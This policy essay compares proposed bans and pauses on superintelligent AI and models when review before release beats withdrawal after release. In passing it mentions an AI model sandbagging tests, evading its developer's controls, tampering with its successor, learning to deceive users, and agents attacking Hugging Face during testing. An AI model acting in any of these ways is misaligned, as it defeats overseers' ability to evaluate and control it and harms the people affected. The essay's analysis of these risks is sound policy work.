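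| Question | Sanders–Casar bill | PauseAI's proposal | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines the forbidden model? | Ability for the ban, compute for the pause | Size, compute or expected ability | Compute, plus a list of approved methods |
| Which stages count? | Training, modification, fine-tuning and deployment | Training and deployment | Training, further training and research |
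| What happens to existing weights? | Officials could disable dangerous systems and supervise the destruction of superintelligence | No rule | People may keep running them, with a cap on further training |
| Who has to obey? | Any "person or entity" | All UN member states | Member states, including their armed forces |
| Is publishing research restricted? | Not in the sponsors' summary | Possibly, for more efficient algorithms | Yes, for prohibited research |
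| Who checks? | A new federal department | An international agency | Inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence |
| When does it end? | The ban never; the pause when the department is ready | When safety can be guaranteed, perhaps never | When a list of safety conditions is met, perhaps after decades |

### Whether the ban would catch models already in use

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill first defined superintelligence more broadly. Their 3 September definition covered any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

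Those words would probably have covered models already on sale, though they do not specify which humans to compare a model with. Leading models in 2026 outperform most adults at programming, mathematics, translation and written exams in law and medicine, which is a broad range by any ordinary reading. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, far fewer models qualify, or none. The summary also has the new agency supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so the choice of comparison could decide whether officials had to destroy products that hundreds of millions of people use.

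The bill as introduced is narrower because it covers only models that surpass people in most fields. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the phrase "human cognitive abilities" doesn't specify which people a model should be compared with. Congress could fix this by naming the tests, the fields and the group of people, and letting the department update them. Companies would then train their models to score just below the threshold on those tests, so officials would also need some tests that they keep private.

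The other half of the definition, the ability to disempower humanity, describes the danger better but can't be tested directly. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence similarly, as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. To avoid having to prove that a model could do this, they presume that anyone who trains one beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count the operations used in training.

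The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would ban modifying any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which could stop a company from repairing a model as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Like an approval rule, the bill needs an exception for changes that only restrict what a model does. The pause would also not cover Moonshot's Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

### How to ban an ability that nobody can measure yet

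A developer finds out what a model can do by testing it after training. By then the weights exist, so if the model is dangerous, a ban on creating it has already failed. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

A great advantage of a fixed compute limit is that everyone knows beforehand what it forbids. But it will also forbid many harmless models and, as algorithms improve, eventually permit dangerous ones. To delay the second problem, the draft agreement sets the limit low. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the proposed maximum. The low limit allows algorithms to improve somewhat before permitted models become dangerous, but it also forbids new general models that would almost certainly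 be safe.

Another approach is to allow a large run but interrupt it for tests. Developers already save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intermediate stages, which testers can examine before the model is finished. Under the draft agreement, officials could demand checkpoints of runs within the permitted range and order a pause if they found worrying abilities.

How well this works depends on the spacing. Take a run of 10^26 operations, with a test at 10^24 and another each time the total doubles:

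- Seven tests take place before the end, the last at 6.4 × 10^25 operations.
- The developer spends the remaining 36% of the compute without another test.
- Testing at every 10% increase would make the gaps much smaller, but would take 49 tests.

If each test left 29,000 chips idle for three days at $2 per chip-hour, seven tests would cost about $29 million and 49 would cost about $205 million, compared with $139 million for the whole run. A developer could give the chips other work in the meantime, which would reduce the cost but not the delay.

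A half-trained model can also seem weaker than it is. Post-training brings out abilities that are hard to see in a base model, so testers would have to tune each checkpoint before judging it. A checkpoint that fails the test is already a dangerous model, so a rule with stopping points has to require the developer to seal or delete it. Otherwise the developer would retain a model that the ban was meant to prevent.

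The authority could instead demand a safety argument before training starts. The developer would predict the model's abilities from smaller models, explain how it would keep the new one under control, and wait for permission. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's November proposals include a compulsory risk assessment at this stage. The rule's strictness would depend on the standard of proof. PauseAI wants a guarantee of safety, which nobody can give for a model more powerful than GPT-4, so its rule amounts to a ban on such models. If a plausible plan were enough, nearly every well-staffed company would pass.

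These methods work better together. A compute threshold would determine who has to apply, and the safety argument would have to include forecasts of the model's scores at each checkpoint. Training would stop if the model did much better than forecast, even if its scores were still below the level considered dangerous, because the safety argument would have relied on that forecast. The combination would not catch a model that deliberately did badly on tests, or an ability that nobody thought to test.

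The growth limit in the SAFE AI Act faces the same difficulty. Officials can forbid a company to raise its models' abilities by more than a certain amount in six months, but the company finds out only after training that it has broken the rule. Officials would have to apply the limit to checkpoints or to inputs such as compute. The outline would help with this because, according to Hashim and colleagues, it would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine checkpoints during training.

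### Tuning, distillation and research done by AI

A ban would have to cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, because much of a model's capability comes from these later stages. The draft agreement counts both as training. It also sets a separate limit for existing models, meant to stop developers from turning an old model into a much stronger one.

Someone could exceed that limit without being monitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, somebody with half a million dollars' worth of chips could take an open-weight model and reach the 10^23 limit on further training in 73 days. The largest models need more memory for training than 16 chips have, but many smaller ones would fit. Scher and colleagues expect that officials might have to lower the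 exemption to eight chips, which would double the time.

The draft agreement covers distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a stronger one's output, more clearly than the Sanders–Casar pause does. A distillation run might take only 6 × 10^23 operations. Under the agreement, inspectors would have to approve the run and check that its methods were on the approved list. The pause would not apply to the run, which is far below the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, though the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence.

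AI systems that do AI research are a newer problem. The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption, made in August 2025, that those models could not do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is now out of date, since Anthropic already uses Claude to help design its successor. A company that obeyed every training limit could still use its existing models to look for better training methods, so a ban written today would have to cover that use.

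Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring what models are used for would be much more intrusive than monitoring training. It would also be hard without knowing how much research the models do. A bill from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would let federal evaluators request companies' own estimates of how much AI development work models complete without human review. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, describes this as a monitoring measure. It would not forbid anything, but a ban on automated research would need figures of this kind.

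### Banning research and its publication

The draft agreement also forbids some research by humans. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take 10^22 in a little over six years, and nobody would monitor a training run that small. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

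The proposed ban would prohibit research into better general training methods, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish such research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, would stay legal. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The proposal describes this monitoring as feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the top conferences.

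A ban on publishing training methods would restrict ordinary freedoms more than any other part of the plan, and American courts might strike it down. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone writes it down. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this doctrine violates free speech. A ban on publishing training methods would cover a much larger and more public field. PauseAI suggests enforcing it the way countries enforce bans on illegal pornography, but moderators would find a banned algorithm harder to recognise than a banned image, because the same algorithm can be written as many different equations or programs.

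Unless a ban also restricts research, its compute limit has to keep falling until it covers home computers, because research reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Supporters of a long ban therefore have to accept controls on either research or ordinary computers. A ban of two or three years could work without either.

### What chemical and biological weapons treaties can teach

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), an earlier draft, already borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention, in force since 1997, forbids members to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons. Because the ban covers retaining weapons, countries that already had them had to declare and destroy them while inspectors watched. Members declared 97 production facilities, according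 to Scher and colleagues, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids almost the same acts but has no comparable inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It did so partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose commercial secrets. AI companies would raise both objections to inspections of their data centres.

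A ban on AI models could copy the chemical treaty's list of forbidden acts. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. Adding "retaining" would make clear that a company must give up a forbidden model it already has, instead of leaving this to the new department's power to disable systems. The ban could also copy the treaty's declarations by having every developer list the models it holds above a certain size, including checkpoints, and where it stores them.

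Verified destruction would work much less well for AI models than for chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Although Syria's declaration was incomplete, most of its arsenal was removed, whereas destroying copies of a model's weights achieves almost nothing if the developer hides even one.

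Stored weights are more like germs, since a tiny sample can grow into a new supply, and the treaty that covers germs, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. Training a frontier model is more like making chemical weapons on a large scale, because both need a big, conspicuous facility. Inspectors could therefore do a good job of checking that nobody is training a forbidden model, but they would struggle to check that nobody has kept one. This is the best argument for imposing a ban before the dangerous model exists.

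The draft agreement accepts that it cannot remove models people have already downloaded. By its count, between 50 and 100 models were above its training limit in mid-2025, many of them with open weights. It would let people run these models but prevent large changes to them. This is sensible as long as no existing model is dangerous by itself, which becomes less likely with every year that passes without an agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control use as well as training.

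### Governments, armed forces and inspections

A ban that covered only companies would leave out military and intelligence agencies, the organisations best able to build a dangerous model in secret. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on superintelligence would apply to any "person or entity". American courts usually presume that "person" does not include the federal government, and they might or might not read "entity" more broadly, so Congress should name the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies if it wants to bind them.

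The draft agreement binds governments, so its limits apply to their armed forces too. But sensitive sites could have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries may want no monitoring at all, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. The compromise on inspections is hard to avoid, but it weakens the checks where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

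The United States and China could also each veto an inspection of a suspicious site on their own territory. A host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council had approved the visit unanimously, and those two countries would be the council's only initial members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. However, no member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

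The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the inspection data and encouraging them to use satellites, intercepted communications and informers. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If a government or company persisted in building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Members would agree not to retaliate for a strike that followed the rules. A nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would not have made that promise, so enforcement could start a war far more destructive than most AI accidents. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but someone who puts the chance of that at 1% might reasonably refuse to accept it.

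### When a ban would end

The Sanders–Casar pause would end when the new department was ready, which is weak evidence that the models were safe. This condition would also give the president a lot of control over the length of the pause. A president could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, or extend it for years by leaving posts empty. Congress could set a maximum length for the pause, a minimum standard for the rules, or both.

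Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that concern safety directly. Researchers would need a several-year record of solving alignment problems, and agreement that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Amendments need a unanimous council, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force. In an emergency, the technical director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would last only 30 days without the council's approval. These limits are more flexible than the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which officials could only raise.

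A long ban would be easier to justify if it specified what evidence would be enough to lift it. "Agreement that the methods work" could mean a vote of a scientific panel, or that no influential party objects, in which case the ban might never end. If a panel published its criteria and set a fixed date for each decision, developers would at least know what they had to demonstrate.

### What voluntary slowing achieves

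A ban is unlikely to become American law soon. WLRN reported that in September Amodei called for slower progress and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, but President Trump dismissed the idea. The Democrats won large majorities in the November elections, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need the votes of 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

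For now, companies decide for themselves whether to slow down. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office complained on 3 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to stop development if it became unsafe, but that none had done anything meaningful about it. This was slightly unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some work on Astra in August. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

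The delay will probably postpone dangerous abilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic is still running smaller experiments and its competitors can carry on training. For example, if Anthropic's large training runs accounted for a tenth of all progress towards those abilities, stopping them for 42 days would postpone the abilities by about four days.

Nobody knows the true share, and the calculation leaves out what Anthropic may gain if it uses the six weeks to better protect the new model's weights. But a ban that stopped only one company's large training runs, while research and everyone else's runs continued, would have the same weakness.

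### Rivals, hidden projects and lost benefits

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so they propose an international ban. Early in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The fear that authoritarian states would get ahead is a very strong objection to a permanent ban in one country, but a much weaker one to a treaty that the United States and China would both enforce, though neither government has offered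 such a deal.

Even with a treaty, a government might train a model in secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000. At the speed they assume for their 16-chip cluster, 1,000 hidden chips would break the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days but take more than three years to reach 10^26. So inspectors might well miss a violation, but would have a long time to discover an attempt to train a model as large as today's frontier models. How long they would have depends on the restrictions on research, because better algorithms would let the hidden site do more with the same chips.

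Critics also worry about a surge when the ban ends. Suppose a pause stops large training runs for two years, while the compute a leading developer could buy grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The first run after the pause could then have 4^2 × 3^2 = 144 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without a pause, developers might have reached the same level through several models and learned from the faults of each. The authority could avoid most of the surge by raising the limit gradually. If it allowed a threefold increase every six months, with tests in between, developers would need five steps to use all the extra compute, and they would have a strong incentive to lobby for fewer.

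The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and the draft agreement would let people continue using existing general models. These allowances would preserve much of what AI already does for medicine and science, but not what better general models might add. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry, but the benefit of a ban is how much it lowers the risk. If it cut a 10% chance only to 9%, because other countries went ahead or someone cheated, the case for giving up decades of better medicine would be much weaker than if it cut the chance to 1%.

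## When is it better to release first and correct later?

American companies can sell most products without government approval. If a new toaster starts a fire, its owner can sue the maker. But companies need approval before selling drugs or aircraft. An economic theory from the 1980s explains this difference fairly well, and it also helps identify which dangers of AI can be left to lawsuits or withdrawal orders after release.

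### Suing afterwards or checking beforehand

A government can reduce accidents by making people pay for the harm they cause or by setting safety rules they must follow beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

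Liability works better when a company knows more about the risk than officials do, because the company can choose the most effective precautions. AI developers know more about their models than governments do, but they too may understand new dangers poorly. OpenAI's staff saw early signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face but did not understand the danger well.

A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could remove a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion in harm. Removing that risk is worth $10 billion to society. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion in court, so its owners have no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on removing the risk. Insurers could narrow this gap by requiring precautions in return for cover, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers are adding more exclusions to their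 policies as AI-related losses grow.

Victims have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face couldn't name the developer behind the July attack until OpenAI came forward, and a criminal's private conversations with a model would be even harder to trace. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers who join a system of private oversight from negligence claims and similar lawsuits over users' misuse. By Shavell's reasoning, this exchange is fair only if the private overseers are strict, because they would be doing the courts' job.

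Lawsuits cost money only when something goes wrong, whereas reviewing models before release costs money for every model. This is a good reason not to review millions of small AI products, but a weak reason not to review frontier models, because only about a dozen companies make them.

For a catastrophe, every consideration except the developer's better knowledge favours checking beforehand. Even *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which proposes liability rules for frontier developers, accepts that lawsuits come too late to prevent all harms and that regulation is also needed. For everyday harm, such as a billing program that overcharges customers, the victims can usually find the company and the company can pay.

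### A small model of the choice

A withdrawal order issued after release may still prevent most of the harm. Whether it is enough without a review before release depends on how much harm it prevents and how much the review would cost. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 1% |
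| s | Chance that a review catches a dangerous model | 50% |
| H | Harm a dangerous model does if nobody withdraws it | $1,000 billion |
| r | Share of that harm that withdrawal would still prevent | Varies |
| B | Benefit of a safe model per month | $1 billion |
| d | Delay caused by the review | 2 months |
| f | Chance that the review wrongly blocks a safe model | 5% |
| T | Months of use before a better model replaces it | 12 |

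If the government releases first, the expected harm is p·H·(1−r). A review catches a share s of the dangerous models, so it saves p·s·H·(1−r). The cost falls on safe models: each loses d months of use, and the ones that the review wrongly blocks also lose the remaining T − d months. Reviewing first is better when:

p·s·H·(1−r) > (1−p)·B·[d + f·(T−d)]

With the example numbers, in billions of dollars:

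- The left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 × (1−r) = 5 × (1−r).
- The right side is 0.99 × 1 × [2 + 0.05 × 10] = 2.475.
- Review wins when 1−r is more than 0.495, so when r is below about one half.

The answer changes a lot with the size of the harm:

| Harm (H) | Review first is better if withdrawal would prevent |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | Never better |
| $500 billion | Less than 1% of the harm |
| $1,000 billion | Less than about 50% |
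| $2,000 billion | Less than about 75% |
| $10,000 billion | Less than about 95% |

The answer also depends on how the developer releases the model. Suppose that withdrawal would prevent 90% of the harm from a closed model, because the host can cut off every user at once. The review then saves $0.5 billion and costs about $2.5 billion, so releasing first is better. If the developer publishes the same model's weights, withdrawal might prevent only 5% of the harm. The review then saves $4.75 billion, nearly twice its cost.

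The choice also depends on how long the review takes. A one-month review would be worthwhile whenever withdrawal prevented less than about 69% of the harm. A five-month review would not be worthwhile even if withdrawal prevented none of it. If the chance of danger were 0.1% instead of 1%, releasing first would always be better at this level of harm. Disagreements about approval rules are often mainly about the chance of danger (p) and the size of the harm (H), and no existing test measures either well.

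### What the formula leaves out

H should include only harm that depends on release. The developer keeps its copy whether the government refuses a model or withdraws it, so the risk from that copy is a reason for better security, deletion or limits on internal use, but hardly a reason to review releases. The risk from copies held by other people is a much better reason for review, because a review can prevent those copies from being made.

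The benefit B is also easy to overstate. Customers can keep using the previous model during a review, so they lose only the improvement. If the improvement is worth $0.25 billion a month, the review is worthwhile unless withdrawal would prevent more than about 88% of the harm. The formula also leaves out the value of the extra time defenders get to repair their systems during a delay.

Other omitted factors favour releasing first. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) shows why a regulator who will be judged in hindsight may limit or delay approval even when no new information is coming. A law that promises a two-month review could therefore lead to longer delays and more mistaken refusals than Congress intended.

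Releasing a model also produces information about its effects. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities, such as company mergers, that are hard to undo and whose effects become clear only after they begin. If undoing them took no effort, a regulator could let every activity start and observe the results. Withdrawing a closed model is easy compared with separating two merged companies, but undoing an open-weight release is practically impossible.

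*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) presents a fuller model in which a company tests a product, launches it, and withdraws it if the evidence becomes bad enough. The paper finds that approval should be lenient when a product brings large benefits to people other than its maker, because strict rules discourage companies from testing useful products. Its example of lenient approval is the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators authorised after less than two years of tests, while a drug takes twelve years on average to get from early testing to approval. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the regulators grounded the plane only after the second.

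The large benefits that frontier models could bring to others may be a weaker argument for lenient approval than Henry and colleagues' model suggests. In their model, a bad product does damage only while it stays on the market, so withdrawing it prevents further harm. That suits a drug with side effects, but if an AI model has already taught someone to make a pathogen, most of the harm may come after the withdrawal.

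Developers also change their behaviour in response to the rules. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between building a product and investigating its dangers, and a regulator that can act only after launch. Letting the regulator ban the product without proof of harm is efficient only when the expected harm is large. However, the fines and bans that lead the regulator to the right decisions leave the company with no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is modest, discovering a danger only gets the company fined. When it is large, proof lets the company avoid a ban, but the fine then takes all its profit.

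An AI law could reduce this problem by punishing companies less for dangers they report early than for ones they hide. Figueroa and colleagues had in mind products, such as asbestos, that a maker can't easily change after discovering a fault. Their results therefore apply better to open-weight models than to closed ones, which a developer can repair after release.

### Concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that checking models in advance could be more dangerous than the models. A general-purpose model can always be used for harm, just as a computer or a pen can. He says a regulator who insists on safety will therefore end up allowing the public only narrow services, while people inside a few companies keep the full models. If AI becomes very powerful, those people will have an enormous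 advantage over everyone else. Others will try to steal the weights, or to take control of the companies and licensing boards that decide who gets access.

Howard would regulate how people use models instead. He would require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he would support open models so that more people could work on defences.

Developing a model can cause harm, because developers run their models while training and testing them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such tests. He was therefore wrong in one step of his argument, where he wrote that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

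His concern about power is stronger, and it becomes more serious because a company whose model fails a review may keep a tool that no customer or competitor can have. The best reply is to make the refusal cover the company's own use of the model as well. A licensing board would still have great power over who can compete, which is a good reason to give it a narrow remit and published criteria, and to let courts review its decisions.

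Howard's suspicion of large companies remains common. When Amodei called in June 2026 for a legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's accompanying Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed duties only for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This partly addresses the accusation, since small rivals would avoid the costs, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

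### Rules for uses and rules for companies

Some faults appear only when people use a product in practice. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that the tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A reviewer who relied on the internal tests would probably have approved it, while a rule requiring each hospital to check it on its own patients could have revealed the problem.

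This is a good argument for regulating uses, but it doesn't apply to every danger of frontier models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that training may give a model a tendency to deceive people. The model's customers are unlikely to detect this tendency and may themselves be deceived.

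Rules on use can also burden many more people than rules on developers. A Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions in areas such as jobs, insurance and health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the bill might cover an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

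Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a law could deal with risks that are not properties of a single model, such as careless hiring, theft of training methods, or dangers that arise when a company combines several models. A company's spending also changes more slowly than its technology. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took too little compute to come under that year's California bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law covering only models with known dangerous properties would give companies a reason not to look for those properties, much as in Figueroa and colleagues' model.

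A spending threshold has the same weakness as a compute threshold, because a company that distils a stronger model might spend only a small fraction of $1 billion. Officials would again need the power to add individual models after testing them.

Choosing which companies to supervise also doesn't determine when to stop a model. A law regulating companies could require approval before every release or just a yearly report. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately left that choice open.

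### Building resilience instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for resilience to become central to managing AI risks. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping those models out of the wrong hands.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay people to find weaknesses in the software of schools and hospitals. These measures help whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and the essay argues that they came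 to be used mainly for defense because defenders had access to them too.

The essay judges a government intervention by three marks:

- It acts on expected harm before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arguably had all three. An approval law that Congress debated and passed would avoid the third. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that even modest restrictions would escalate, because open-weight models follow closed ones within months, and a government that wants to keep an ability scarce would have to restrict the open models next. They recall that the American government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and opened a criminal investigation of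 a programmer. It later gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the foundation of online banking.

The main difficulty with this position is that resilience takes time to build. Anthropic's framework also calls for resilience, but notes that the most important investments, such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, take years. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves admit that the US government is bad at this sort of work, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Resilience also does little to protect against a model that tampers with its successor inside a company.

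In the worked example, resilience reduces H. If better defences cut H from $1,000 billion to $500 billion, reviewing first would be worthwhile only if withdrawal prevented almost none of the harm. So the better a country prepares, the more safely it can release models first. The case for a short review of the most dangerous abilities is stronger until those defences exist.

### How certain a government should be

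The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets a high bar for stopping a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing a Politico report of 16 October 2026, says the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for a court order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

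The FRONTIER Act uses the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and so did an earlier House draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* compares the clause to California's SB 53, but SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk to decide what companies must assess and report. A threshold that is reasonable for reporting may be too high for an emergency order, particularly when the law also requires the risk to be imminent.

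Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft bill wouldn't let the government act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that it leaves out harms such as fraud. The omission of fraud is partly answered by existing law, since fraud is already illegal and its victims can sue. But a fraud that takes $100 from each of five million people costs $500 million, and hardly any of them will hire a lawyer. Regulation works better here under Shavell's theory, because the company could escape most of the lawsuits. That regulation needn't mean shutting down the whole model, since officials might be able to make the developer disable one feature.

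Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the recent AI incidents caused harm on the scale the bill addresses. The bill concerns future harm, so a judge could still decide that an incident like the July attack showed a risk of something much worse. But the department would have to persuade the judge that the worse event was imminent, which is hard when nobody fully understands the model.

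The same kind of arithmetic shows how much certainty an order needs. Suppose that q is the chance that a released model is dangerous, G is the harm that a suspension would prevent, and m is its length in months. Suspending the model is worthwhile when q·G > (1−q)·B·m, which means that q has to be more than B·m ÷ (G + B·m). If the model is again worth $1 billion a month, the required chances are:

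| Harm prevented (G) | 18-day suspension | 12-month suspension |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 38% | 92% |
| $10 billion | 6% | 55% |
| $100 billion | 0.6% | 11% |

No single standard of proof suits all of these cases. Officials should be able to order a short pause on fairly weak evidence if the possible harm is very large, but should need much stronger evidence to keep a model off the market for a year. If they disabled only one feature for 18 days, and that feature provided a tenth of the model's benefit, a 6% chance of preventing $1 billion in harm would be enough.

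The FRONTIER Act partly follows this pattern, since its provisional orders need less evidence than its final ones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so going to court need not take long. The larger problem is that the judge would apparently have to find that a catastrophe is imminent before ordering even a brief pause.

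Anthropic's framework lists more flexible options. One would permit temporary measures that lapse unless a court upholds them. Another would let an agency seek to block a company's further models if the company had skipped a required evaluation or given the outside evaluator too little time or access. Such failures are much easier to prove than a model's danger, and this option would stop a company from benefiting from a lack of evidence that it caused. According to press reports, the draft bill contains neither option.

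With a low bar, an official could use short suspensions to punish a company. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticises the June order for relying on powers not designed for AI and for giving Anthropic no due process, whether or not the government was right about the risk. He also argues that the government can't build the expertise to regulate AI in days or even months, so it has to start before a crisis. A policy of releasing first needs that early start just as much, since withdrawal prevents little harm if officials learn of the danger late. A law with a low bar for short orders should forbid officials to renew them on the same evidence, or a series of 18-day pauses could keep a model off the market for a year without anyone having to prove that it was dangerous.
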